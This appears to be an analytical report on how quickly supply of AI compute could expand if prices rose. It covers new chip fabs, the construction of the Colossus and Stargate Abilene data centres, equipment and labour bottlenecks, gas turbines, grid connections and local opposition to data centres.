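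Optimists argue that SMIC and CXMT have progressed quickly since they started, and that export controls guarantee Chinese toolmakers customers who would otherwise buy from ASML. Sceptics would answer that most of China's fab equipment is still foreign after more than a decade of subsidies. A company that can buy EUV scanners freely could probably enter faster than China's chipmakers have. But few private investors would accept such low yields for so long, so China's progress also reflects a government's willingness to fund chipmaking when profit is not the main aim.

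### What new producers could add

In the first year after a tenfold price rise, newcomers would add almost no output. Terafab would be running test wafers at best. Rapidus might be making 6,000 wafers a month, about 2% of TSMC's combined 3 nm and 2 nm capacity at the end of 2026, but it planned that output long before any such price rise. SMIC could add some 7 nm wafers if it had machines and clean rooms ready.

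Over the five-year horizon, we assume TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm capacity grows by 25% a year, from 270,000 wafers a month to about 820,000 at the end of 2031. The table converts newcomers' output into equivalent TSMC wafers, adjusting for differences in yield and computing power.

| Wafers per month, end of 2031 | Sceptical case | Optimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Terafab | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Rapidus | 3,000 | 30,000 |
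| China | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| Total, as a share of TSMC's capacity | 2% | 20% |

The optimistic figure for China assumes that SMIC triples its wafer output and doubles its yield. A gain of about 5% seems most likely, which is an elasticity of only 0.02. Part of that gain would happen without a price rise. Intel and Samsung could probably add more than the newcomers because they already have fabs, scanners and engineers.

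New fabs could reduce total output for a while if scanners are the bottleneck. Suppose Terafab has 100 of the world's 755 scanners at the end of 2030 but gets a 20% yield on large AI dies where TSMC would get 45%. The world would then produce about 7% fewer AI dies than if TSMC had those scanners and enough clean rooms to use them. But if Thompson is right that only a credible rival will make TSMC take more risks, Terafab could increase supply before it sells any chips.

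Newcomers could matter more after ten years. If Terafab reached its full target, it could make chips for 49 gigawatts a year. That is 10% of what the world's scanners could support in 2036 if ASML's shipments grow by 8% a year after 2028, and 4% if they grow by 30%. But Terafab would use ASML's scanners, so it would add to world output only if its orders led ASML to build more scanners or if other chipmakers lacked the fabs to use the ones it bought.

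ASML sold about 160 EUV scanners between 2018 and 2022, its first five years of volume sales. If a Chinese maker matched that from 2032 to 2036, it would add 4–9% to the number of scanners in use, though its machines would probably be slower. If both projects succeeded completely, they could together raise output by 8–19%. Allowing for the chance that one or both fail, 5–10% is a more reasonable estimate for ten years, which implies an elasticity of 0.02 to 0.04.

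## Building data centres: Colossus in Memphis and Stargate in Abilene

Data centres are much quicker to build than fabs. In Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's company xAI had 100,000 chips online about four months after it started work in an empty factory. In Abilene, Texas, OpenAI's Stargate project started from open ground. Its first building took 16 months and all eight took 29. When chips are scarce, saving a few months can be worth more than the building itself. Paying more can save some of that time, but it can't quickly produce more large transformers or trained electricians.

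### The parts and the order of work

An AI data centre consists of large halls full of server racks, plus the equipment that powers and cools them. Transformers in a substation lower the voltage of the high-voltage electricity from the grid. Switchgear then routes the current around the site and cuts off faults. If the grid fails, batteries carry the load until backup generators start. Liquid flowing through metal plates carries heat away from the chips, and chillers or cooling towers release the heat outdoors.

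Builders quote a site's size as either IT power, which covers the servers and network, or facility power, which adds cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI assumes that peak facility power is 1.2 times IT power at the big cloud companies' sites and 1.4 times elsewhere.

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Land, design and permits | several months to two years |
| Clearing, foundations, shell and roof | 8–11 months |
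| Electrical fit-out, cooling and servers | 5–8 months after the roof |
| Servers and network alone | about 3 months, overlapping with the fit-out |

The first row is a rough range. The other rows are inferred from the buildings at Abilene, which hold 50,000 chips each, and from Epoch AI's default assumption that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is on. Large sites open in stages, so the first chips can be running while crews are still pouring foundations for other buildings. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that sites took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of facility power.

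### Colossus: 122 days in an old factory

Musk announced in September 2024 that xAI had brought Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, online in 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, 2024). Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, which relies partly on satellite images, dates the start of construction to 24 April, when a new road appeared on the site. That was 131 days before Musk's announcement, so his figure is about right. The images are better evidence for the start date than for the finish date, which rests mainly on Musk's word.

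xAI used an existing factory, which the appliance maker Electrolux had opened in 2012 and closed in 2020, leaving a large hall with a 15-megawatt power supply, according to Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*. At Abilene, clearing the land and putting up a shell took 8 to 11 months, and the remaining work took 5 to 8. Only that remaining work is comparable with xAI's four months. xAI was still faster, and it installed more IT power (139 megawatts, compared with 103 in one Abilene building).

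xAI saved time on Colossus by preparing the hall, power, cooling and servers in parallel, and by using temporary equipment. The factory's original power supply could have run only about a ninth of the servers. xAI brought in mobile gas generators, and Colossus started up four months after the first generators arrived, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects. By May 2025 the site was getting 150 megawatts from the grid.

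The permanent equipment took much longer. xAI connected a second substation around March 2025 and a third between that autumn and February 2026. It also replaced its air-cooled chillers with large cooling towers. During the changeover, Epoch AI's estimate of the site's working IT power fell temporarily from 340 to 268 megawatts. Colossus had its permanent power and cooling 18 to 22 months after work began, close to the 18 to 24 months builders had originally quoted Musk, though by then the site was more than twice its original size. xAI had mostly changed the order of the work, getting the chips running before it finished the permanent infrastructure.

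xAI's later claims are harder to match with the images. The company says it doubled Colossus to about 200,000 chips in another 92 days, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories*. Epoch AI puts that milestone in February 2025, 168 days after the first. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, also says it brought the first cluster of a second Memphis site online in 91 days. *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue* cites the claim from SpaceX's prospectus, along with an industry benchmark of two years for a 100-megawatt site on open ground. But Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* shows crews clearing land in late February 2025 and the first cluster running in October, almost eight months later. SpaceX may have started counting when the servers arrived.

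Eight months is still very fast for 239 megawatts. Colossus 2 also began with an existing building. It had 946 megawatts of IT power by June 2026, less than 16 months after clearing began, and 1,246 megawatts by late November, making it the largest known AI data centre.

### Abilene: eight buildings on open ground

At Abilene, the developer Crusoe puts up the buildings, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Crews began clearing land at the end of May 2024. The dates below come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

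| Date | Buildings running | IT power, megawatts | Months since clearing began | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 103 | 16 | Crusoe's announcement, images |
| 24 December 2025 | 2 | 206 | 19 | state filing, images |
| 23 May 2026 | 4 | 412 | 24 | images, Oracle's statements |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 618 | 27 | Oracle's results call |
| 1 November 2026 | 8 | 824 | 29 | projection from earlier buildings |

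The September 2026 figure is the most reliable, because Oracle told investors that it had delivered six buildings with 618 megawatts. The last row is the least reliable, because Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings.

The first 206 megawatts at Abilene took 19 months to add, and the last 618 took about ten. Crusoe sped up the site by working on more buildings at once, which requires more crews and equipment. Epoch AI estimates that buildings 3 and 4 still took about 16 months each, as long as the earlier ones.

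Even this site had a head start on power, because a 200-megawatt substation, built in 2022 and expanded in 2024, was big enough for the first two buildings. A new one-gigawatt substation did not look almost complete until January 2026. The site also has its own gas turbines.

The buildings needed months of work after they had roofs. Building 4 had its roof by September 2025 but probably wasn't running until May 2026. In July 2026 the last four buildings had roofs, and crews were still working inside them.

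Colossus 2 and Abilene each passed a gigawatt of facility power about four months later than Epoch AI had forecast in November 2025. It had expected Colossus 2 to do so in February 2026 and Abilene in July. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), builders at five other Stargate sites, planned at 1.2 to 2.2 gigawatts each, started between mid-2025 and early 2026 and expect to finish in late 2028. Each site would therefore take roughly three years to build.

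### Electrical and cooling equipment

Builders usually order equipment long before they need it. The North American lead times below come from *Supply chain* by the construction consultancy Linesight, McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out* and The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines*.

| Equipment | Lead time in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Large power transformers | 128 weeks on average, 3–5 years for the biggest |
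| Large generators | 100–105 weeks |
| Medium-voltage switchgear | mostly 30–40 weeks, up to 80 |
| Smaller transformers | up to 50 weeks |
| Chillers, cooling towers and air handlers | 24–40 weeks |
| Prefabricated cooling modules | about 38 weeks |

Cooling equipment and most switchgear can arrive while a building is going up, but large transformers take too long. If a site needs a large transformer 14 months after clearing begins, a builder facing the average lead time has to order it about 15 months before clearing begins.

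Manufacturers have let their queues grow much more than their prices. Lead times for large generators rose from 60–70 weeks in 2024 to over 100, while Linesight's price indices for the main types of equipment rose only 8–19% between early 2024 and late 2026. A buyer who offered ten times the price could probably take someone else's place in the queue. That would speed up one data centre by delaying another project, though AI companies as a group could still gain if the delayed project was a factory or a housing estate.

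More than 80% of the suppliers Linesight surveyed are building or expanding factories, so the queues should eventually shorten. Builders can also do without some equipment. Epoch AI notes that backup generators at the largest AI sites increasingly cover much less than the full load. A company that accepts occasional outages can avoid part of a two-year wait.

Prefabrication saves site labour and lets more work happen in parallel, because factories assemble cooling or electrical equipment into modules that crews only have to connect on site. The benefit is limited because the modules contain the same scarce parts and take skilled factory workers to build. Prefabricated cooling modules now take longer to arrive than they did in 2024, and their prices have risen faster than those of ordinary cooling equipment.

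### Electricians

Electrical work makes up 45–70% of the cost of building a data centre, according to *The DATA CENTER Surge*, by the electricians' union IBEW. The trade group Associated Builders and Contractors estimates that American construction as a whole needs 349,000 more workers in 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

Higher pay attracts workers quickly. On the hiring platform Skillit, construction workers earn 32% more at data centres than on other projects, according to Fortune (2025). In Abilene the data centres pay electricians $35 an hour plus overtime and a daily allowance. The owner of a local firm that could afford only $20 told the Texas Tribune that five workers had left for the data centres, some after five or eight years with the firm.

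These electricians add to the number available for data centres, but not to the total number of electricians. Labour is easier to expand here than in chip production, because America has roughly 800,000 electricians, most of whom work on other things, while perhaps a thousand people in the world make mirrors for EUV scanners. Training new electricians is slower than hiring them from other work, since an apprenticeship usually takes four or five years.

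Overtime can help in the meantime. A crew that works 60 hours a week instead of 40 finishes a job in two-thirds of the time if it stays equally productive. If the extra hours pay time and a half, the average hour costs 17% more. In practice, tired workers slow down and make mistakes, so overtime saves less time than this. More people can't speed up some steps, such as waiting for concrete to harden or testing the power system under load before connecting expensive servers.

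### Capacity in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts of facility power. In late November 2026 it was tracking 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of facility power. It estimates that these sites hold 46% of the world's AI computing power (range 30–79%). If they also account for 46% of the electricity use, the world's AI data centres have about 44 gigawatts of facility power (range 26–68).

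Estimates of yearly additions vary widely. Going from 30 to 44 gigawatts would mean adding 14 in 2026, or somewhat more because many chips sold in late 2025 were not yet running at the end of that year. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that data-centre power needs have been roughly doubling every year. Another doubling would mean adding about 30 gigawatts. Patel forecasts 20 gigawatts for America alone, which would put the world total near the top of this range.

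The research firm Sightline Climate expected 12 gigawatts of new American data-centre capacity in 2026, a third of which was under active construction when Tom's Hardware reported the figure. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) reports that more than 23 gigawatts of IT capacity was under construction worldwide, but that includes data centres that aren't for AI and projects that will open after 2026. A reasonable estimate is that 15 to 30 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity will be added worldwide in 2026.

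Chips now limit this growth more than buildings do, but late buildings still cause shortfalls. Patel said in March that several cloud companies had delivered less computing power than promised because their data centres were behind schedule.

### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion. In its model of a one-gigawatt site, owners must recover 24% of the cost of servers and 13% of the cost of buildings each year, including a return on their investment. The yearly costs below use these rates.

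| Part | Upfront cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and network | $26 billion | $6.2 billion |
| Building, cooling, electrical equipment, land and substation | $12 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Electricity from the grid | none | $0.6 billion |

The AI chips, at about $35,000 each, account for roughly $17 billion of the first row. Electrical equipment is less than 10% of the total cost, according to Tom's Hardware, or under $4 billion. A power plant would be an additional cost for a site that generates its own electricity.

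Other estimates of the total cost per gigawatt differ, mostly because of server costs. The broker Bernstein puts the total at $35 billion and Nvidia at $50–60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein thinks Nvidia's figure anticipates more expensive future chips. Building costs vary less in dollar terms, from about $11.6 billion per gigawatt in Frankfurt to $15.2 billion in Tokyo, according to the consultancy Turner & Townsend, cited in TechRepublic's *Rush to Build AI Data Centers Pushes Global Infrastructure to Limits*.

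### Why delay costs more than the building

According to figures in Patel's interview, a gigawatt of AI capacity rents for $10–13 billion a year, or about $1 billion a month. If a company already has the chips but the building isn't ready, it loses that income while the chips age. The table shows how much earlier a site would have to open to repay a higher construction cost.

| Construction cost per gigawatt | Months needed at current rents | Months needed at ten times the rent |
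|---|---|---|
| $24 billion (twice normal) | 12 | 1.2 |
| $36 billion (three times) | 24 | 2.4 |
| $60 billion (five times) | 48 | 4.8 |

At tenfold rents, paying five times the normal construction cost makes sense if it gets the chips running five months sooner.

This assumes that a month of idle time is lost for good, as it would be if newer chips made the old ones worthless on a fixed date. If the chips worked for five years from whenever they started, a delay would only postpone the income. With a 10% discount rate, a year's delay would then cost about $4 billion at current rents, compared with $12 billion if the time were lost. At tenfold rents, the delay would cost $41 billion to $120 billion, or 3 to 10 times what the building normally costs.

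SpaceX's deal with the AI company Anthropic shows how little a data centre's building can cost compared with what a customer pays for the computing power. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computing power at the two Memphis sites, according to the prospectus text quoted by Willison (2026), though either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that an earlier draft of the prospectus put the cost of the first two clusters at Colossus 2 at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. For 430 megawatts that comes to $1.2 billion, less than one month of Anthropic's payments. The figure must leave out the chips, which would have cost around $11 billion with their servers and network at Epoch AI's rates.

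AI companies therefore have good reason to build more space than they expect to need. A spare one-gigawatt building costs about $1.6 billion a year. If chips would otherwise sit idle, the building lets a company earn about $11.4 billion from them after paying for electricity. The building is therefore worth having if the chance of needing it is more than 14% (1.6 ÷ 11.4). At tenfold rents, a chance of just over 1% is enough. Companies already pay for some capacity years ahead. Patel says that much of Google's planned spending for 2026 is for later years, including construction for 2027 and deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029.

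### How much faster could construction go?

In the first year after a tenfold price rise, builders could add capacity mostly by finishing existing projects sooner and converting empty buildings. If overtime, temporary equipment and workers from other projects brought every opening forward by two months, the year's additions would rise by about a sixth. Ten more conversions the size of the original Colossus would add 1.4 gigawatts, or another 7% if the world would otherwise add 20. Together these would raise additions by nearly a quarter, an elasticity of 0.09. That is probably near the maximum, because the same electricians can't do both jobs and many builders are already rushing.

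Over five years, builders can start new sites and manufacturers can open new factories for transformers and generators. Based on the scanner estimates, fabs might make enough chips for 100 to 200 gigawatts a year around 2030. At $12 billion per gigawatt, housing them would cost $1.2–2.4 trillion a year. Americans now spend about $2.2 trillion a year on all construction, so the United States could not house that many chips without giving up most other building. The lower figure looks achievable if the construction is spread across several countries. Builders would have to train far more electricians, but they wouldn't depend on a single supplier, as fabs do on ASML.

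## Powering data centres: gas turbines, grid connections and local consent

Developers who can't get enough electricity from the grid often plan their own gas-fired power plants, but makers of large gas turbines are already selling delivery slots for 2032 and later. Developers can instead use smaller generators, solar panels with batteries, or spare grid capacity. These usually cost more, but AI companies can afford them because electricity is only about a tenth of the cost of computing. Developers may find it harder to get the consent of people who live near a data centre than to get electricity.

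### Why few firms make large turbines

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it, and sends the hot exhaust through blades that turn a generator. In a combined-cycle plant, the exhaust also boils water for a steam turbine, which raises efficiency from about 40% to more than 60%.

The gas in the newest turbines reaches about 1,600 °C, which is above the melting point of the blades. The blades survive because air flows through fine channels inside them and a ceramic coating protects the surface. To make a blade, a foundry pours a nickel alloy around a ceramic core in a vacuum, then cools the mould slowly from one end so that the metal forms a single crystal or a few long ones. If the core shifts or a stray crystal forms, the foundry has to scrap the blade. Two American companies, Precision Castparts and Howmet, cast many of the world's most advanced blades, and jet engine makers compete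 for the same foundries.

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi make most large gas turbines. New firms can enter the market, but it takes years. South Korea's Doosan Enerbility started developing a large turbine in 2013, finished it in 2019 and had it in commercial use in 2023. By autumn 2026 it had overtaken Siemens Energy in the number of turbines ordered in the United States, according to a headline in ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026).

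### Orders, prices and new factories

| Maker | Gigawatts on order | Yearly output | Planned expansion | Delivery for new orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 122, including reservations | 20 gigawatts | 24 gigawatts in 2028, 30 in 2030 | up to 2032 |
| Siemens Energy | 69, firm orders only | 15–16 gigawatts | large turbines from 35 to 50 a year, medium from 80 to 100 | three years or more |
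| Mitsubishi | 32–35, large turbines only | no figure | double its 2024 capacity | 2031–2034 |

GE Vernova's order figure comes from *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026), and its output plans come from GE Vernova (2026). The Siemens Energy figures come from Utility Dive. The Mitsubishi figures come from *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) and *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (S&P Global, 2026).

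The order figures are not directly comparable because GE Vernova includes reservations, for which customers have paid only a deposit. According to S&P Global, Siemens Energy expected its total, including reservations, to reach 90 to 100 gigawatts by the end of September 2026.

GE Vernova's delivery dates fit its production plans. If its output rises steadily to 30 gigawatts a year, it will ship about 108 gigawatts between October 2026 and the end of 2030. The remaining 14 gigawatts on order would take up about half of 2031.

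Demand still far exceeds output. Mitsubishi's Javier Cavada told S&P Global that customers want more than 100 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity a year, compared with an average of 30 a year in the decade before Covid. The three makers and their smaller rivals probably produce around 50. *Gasturbinen-Boom bei Siemens Energy* (2026) reports 38 gigawatts of new orders in three months. That must be the total for the industry, since Siemens Energy booked only 15 gigawatts in its latest quarter.

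GE Vernova's orders in 2026 cost about 50% more per kilowatt than those in 2025. If its output grows by 50% by 2030, the elasticity over four years is 1. This estimate is almost certainly too high, because prices had started rising before 2025 and some of the growth would have happened anyway. GE Vernova is also responding as much to its long order book as to the price.

AI companies could pay much more than this. If a turbine costs about $600 per kilowatt, a tenfold price rise would add $5.4 billion, or 14%, to the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates a gigawatt of AI capacity costs. Cavada says the bottleneck is the supply chain's capacity, rather than demand or capital.

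The makers could also afford to expand faster. GE Vernova expects $16–17 billion of free cash flow in 2026 and is spending $9 billion to buy Trench, which makes parts for high-voltage grids. Siemens Energy is speeding up a €6 billion share buyback, according to Bloomberg's *Siemens Energy Sees Data Centers Driving Demand Into 2030s* (2026). By contrast, it is investing $1 billion in new turbine and grid-equipment capacity, mostly in America, according to Inspenet. Mitsubishi's finance chief says that doubling capacity does not mean the company will immediately seek twice as many orders. Jaffe cites an analyst who thinks GE Vernova will build its last 10 gigawatts of capacity only if enough customers place firm orders.

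AI companies can get more turbines even if total output doesn't grow. Only about 20% of GE Vernova's gas customers are buying for data centres. If those customers also account for 20% of its turbines, AI companies could get up to five times as many by outbidding everyone else. In practice they would gain less, because some utilities are buying turbines to supply data centres. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, says data centres have taken so much capacity that other customers have postponed their decisions.

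### The boom of 2000 and two busts

Turbine makers have good reason to be cautious. In the late 1990s many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and independent companies rushed to build gas-fired plants. The figures below are approximate.

| Year | Gas-fired capacity added in the United States, gigawatts |
|---|---|
| 1999 | 10 |
| 2000 | 25 |
| 2001 | 40 |
| 2002 | 60 |
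| 2003 | 50 |
| 2004 | 20 |
| 2005 | 15 |

America's yearly additions of gas-fired capacity rose sixfold in three years, although turbine prices rose far less than tenfold. Turbine makers' output grew less than sixfold, because they also sent America turbines that might have gone to other countries. Even so, the industry expanded much faster then than it plans to now. America alone added more gas-fired capacity in 2002 than all the world's turbine makers probably produce in a year today.

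The new plants created a glut of electricity just as gas became more expensive. The energy trader Enron collapsed in December 2001, and the power companies NRG, Mirant and Calpine went bankrupt over the next four years. Developers cancelled many of their turbine orders.

Turbine makers overbuilt again in the 2010s, when wind and solar power left less demand for gas plants than they had expected. In 2017 Siemens estimated that the world's factories could make about 400 large turbines a year but that customers would buy only about 110. Siemens and General Electric, GE Vernova's former parent, cut thousands of jobs, and General Electric wrote off about $22 billion on its power business in 2018. Overcapacity was the gas turbine industry's main issue for most of the past decade, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026).

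Customers could reduce turbine makers' risk with the kind of guarantees that memory buyers now give. Deposits on turbine slots already do this to some extent. But a factory lasts for decades, so a maker also needs to believe that orders will continue after the current backlog is filled.

### What expensive electricity adds to an hour of computing

Patel estimates that an H100 costs its owner $1.40 an hour over five years, including the server and data centre. The original Colossus used 1.39 kilowatts of IT power per H100, or about 1.7 kilowatts with efficient cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a typical price for a large American customer, the electricity costs 14 cents an hour.

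| Electricity price per kilowatt-hour | Electricity per H100-hour | Total cost per H100-hour | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cents | $0.14 | $1.40 | none |
| 16 cents (double) | $0.27 | $1.54 | 10% |
| 24 cents (triple) | $0.41 | $1.67 | 19% |
| 80 cents (tenfold) | $1.36 | $2.62 | 87% |

Patel has seen AI labs pay as much as $2.40 an hour to rent an H100. At that rent, the electricity price could rise eightfold before the owner lost money. If the rent rose to $20 an hour, electricity at ten times today's price would cost only 7% of the rent.

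Newer chips cost more per watt, so electricity is an even smaller share of the cost of running them. In Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt site, tripling the electricity price would raise the total yearly cost by only 14%. AI companies therefore care much more about when they can get power than about what it costs.

### Smaller generators

| Source | Size of one unit | Cost per kilowatt | Typical wait |
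|---|---|---|---|
| Large combined-cycle plant | 400–1,000 megawatts | $2,000–2,800 | 5 years or more |
| Small and aircraft-derived turbines | 5–60 megawatts | $1,000–2,000 | 1–3 years |
| Piston engines | 2–20 megawatts | $1,000–2,000 | 1–2½ years |
| Fuel cells | about 0.3 megawatts | $3,000–4,500 | under a year |
| Solar panels with batteries | any size | $7,000–9,000 for constant power | 1–2 years after permits |

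These are rough estimates, and the waits will lengthen as more data centres order the same equipment.

Aircraft-derived turbines are jet engines adapted to turn a generator. Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026) reports that GE Vernova took orders for 61 of them in one quarter, along with 52 heavy-duty turbines. JPT's *Gas Turbine Order Furthers Baker Hughes’ Attention on Data Centers* reports that Baker Hughes will supply ten small industrial turbines, of 28.3 megawatts each, for data centres in Georgia and Texas, with the first deliveries in 2027. Small turbines usually run without a steam turbine, so they burn about 50% more gas than plants with one to produce the same electricity. They also need many of the same cast parts as jet engines, which limits how quickly makers can produce more.

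Piston engines are large versions of the engines in ships and backup generators. They don't need single-crystal blades, and companies such as Caterpillar and Wärtsilä already make them in series. Generating a gigawatt takes 50 to 500 engines, depending on their size. That many engines need a lot of maintenance, but a few spares can cover for those that fail.

Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Bloom Energy, the main American supplier, says it can deliver 50 megawatts in about three months. But in 2025 it could make only about a gigawatt of fuel cells a year, and it planned to double that capacity by the end of 2026. At current rents for AI computing, a fuel-cell plant that costs $4 billion per gigawatt pays for itself if it gets the chips running four months sooner.

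Solar power is easier to expand, because Chinese factories have spare capacity after the latest polysilicon bust. According to Thunder Said Energy, about 1.6 million tonnes of polysilicon capacity stood idle in 2025. At 2 grams of silicon per watt, that could supply silicon for 800 gigawatts of panels a year. A data centre that runs around the clock needs 4 to 5 gigawatts of panels for each gigawatt it uses, so the idle capacity could in principle supply enough silicon to power another 160 to 200 gigawatts of data centres every year.

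A one-gigawatt data centre running mainly on solar power would need about 100 square kilometres of panels, batteries for the night and gas generators for cloudy weeks. American tariffs keep out most Chinese panels. *Fast, scalable, clean, and cheap enough* (Baranko, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) estimates that an off-grid system with 90% solar power would cost $109 per megawatt-hour, compared with $86 for gas turbines. The difference adds only about 4 cents to the cost of an hour of H100 computing.

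### Grid connections

A developer who wants grid power for a data centre applies to the local utility. Engineers simulate how the grid would handle the new load on the hottest day of the year or when a line failed, then work out which lines and substations the utility has to upgrade. New transmission lines often take about ten years because they cross many owners' land. In 2024 Dominion Energy told developers in northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, that big projects might wait up to seven years for power.

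New power plants wait in a separate queue to connect to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which tracks American queues, found that plants completed in 2023 had typically waited almost five years after applying, compared with less than two in the early 2000s. Only about a fifth of the projects that applied between 2000 and 2018 were running by the end of 2023. When a project drops out, engineers may have to redo the studies for those behind it.

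Developers make the queues longer by asking several utilities to supply the same data centre. In Ohio, the utility AEP had received requests for about 30 gigawatts. In 2025 it began requiring new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserved, even if they used less, for a period of 12 years. The requests fell to about 13 gigawatts. Rules like this shorten the wait for serious buyers without new power lines. Developers can also reuse the connection of a closed factory or power plant, as xAI did in Memphis.

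The biggest quick gain may come from data centres using power flexibly. Utilities build grids for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so much of their equipment is underused the rest of the time. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) calculated that American grids could supply another 76 gigawatts if the new users cut their consumption by 0.25% over the year, and 126 gigawatts if they cut it by 1%. A data centre could do this by pausing some of its work or running on batteries and generators for a few hours at a time. The calculation leaves out bottlenecks in local power lines, so the real gain would be smaller, and it is available only once.

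The price of generating capacity has already risen about tenfold in PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 eastern states. PJM holds auctions in which plant owners promise to have capacity available in a future year. The price jumped from $29 to $270 per megawatt-day in July 2024 and reached a cap of $329 a year later. New plants and upgrades added only about 2.7 gigawatts in the July 2025 auction, or 2% of the 134 gigawatts PJM bought, which implies a supply elasticity of 0.01. The December 2025 auction left PJM 6.6 gigawatts short of its reliability target.

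PJM's auction results exaggerate how weakly supply responds to price. PJM fixes the price for only a year at a time, availability payments are just part of a plant's income, and PJM had stopped accepting most new connection requests while it cleared its backlog. A 15-year contract with a data centre gives a power plant's owner a much better reason to build. But the auctions show that a very high price adds little supply within a year if new plants cannot connect.

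### Will power limit AI by 2030?

Patel argues that scaling power in the United States will not be a problem, but Epoch AI projected in 2024 that power would limit the largest training runs in 2030 before chips did. The range of alternatives supports Patel, as does electricity's small share of computing costs. The amount of power needed is a reason to doubt him. If fabs make chips for 100 gigawatts a year around 2030 and half go to America, its data centres will need another 50 gigawatts every year, two and a half times what Patel expects them to add in 2026.

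The table gives rough guesses at how much new American data-centre demand each source could meet per year around 2030.

| Source | At today's prices, gigawatts a year | At ten times the price, gigawatts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | 10 | 20 |
| Small turbines and piston engines | 5 | 15 |
| Fuel cells | 2 | 8 |
| Solar panels with batteries | 3 | 10 |
| Flexible use of the grid | 10 | 20 |
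| Total | 30 | 73 |

On these guesses, power would fall short of the 50 gigawatts at today's prices but not at ten times those prices. The elasticity of 0.39 is higher than the estimates for scanners over five years. Patel is probably right if AI companies are willing to pay several times the usual price and order early. If chips for 200 gigawatts a year arrived instead, half of them would need 100 gigawatts of new American power a year, more than the right-hand column provides.

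Within one year, a high price could do little more than move engines, small turbines and rental generators from other buyers to data centres. If that powered 2 to 4 gigawatts beyond the 20 that America is adding, the elasticity would be 0.04 to 0.08. Over ten years, turbine makers can add foundries and utilities can finish new lines. Apart from the best turbine blades, most parts of a power system are much easier to copy than an EUV scanner, so the main long-term limit may be where people allow companies to build.

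### Local opposition

Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local data-centre measures on 3 November 2026, according to CNBC. Most of the measures would restrict construction in some way. Voters sided against the data centres on nearly every measure, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

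The concern about bills has some basis. PJM's independent market monitor attributed 63% of the cost of the July 2024 auction, or $9.3 billion, to data centres, and utilities pass such costs on to all their customers. A price that AI companies barely notice can therefore anger millions of households, so a tenfold rise in what these companies pay for power could strengthen the opposition.

Local governments had begun to resist earlier. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting applications for new data centres for a year. The same month, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large project known as Project Blue. Its developer then pursued the same site without annexation by the city, and switched to a cooling system that uses much less water. Developers facing opposition often move or change a project rather than cancel it, but a new site may need its own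 grid studies and permits. If projects accounting for a quarter of the 20 gigawatts due in one year had to move, and each was delayed by a year, 5 gigawatts would open a year late.

Gas generators also cause disputes over air quality. Under the federal Clean Air Act, a plant usually needs a permit before construction starts if it could emit more than 100 or 250 tons a year, depending on the type of plant, of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides. Regulators have up to a year to decide once the application is complete. Here, extra money can help, because developers can often stay under the limit by fitting catalysts that remove most of the nitrogen oxides.

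xAI ran gas turbines in Memphis before it had a permit, on the grounds that they were temporary. The county approved 15 of them in July 2025, and local groups challenged the decision. SpaceXAI, as the business is now called, also faces a possible $6.1 million fine over its data-centre construction in Mississippi and new litigation over the turbines there, according to another headline in ServerNews. The fine would equal less than four hours of Anthropic's payments for computing power at the Memphis sites. A court order to switch off the turbines would matter far more, because no payment could keep them running.

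### What compensation has achieved

Loudoun County in northern Virginia has received more money from data centres than almost anywhere else. They provide a large part of its tax revenue, and the county has cut its property-tax rate by more than a third since 2011. This revenue persuaded residents to accept dozens of data centres over those years, but complaints about noise, power lines and the loss of land for other uses continued. In March 2025 the county ended automatic approval on land zoned for data centres, so each new project now needs a public hearing and a vote.

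Companies have started to offer communities more. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres, and not to ask for local property-tax breaks. The November votes suggest that such promises have not yet persuaded most communities, although few of those communities had been offered the same terms.

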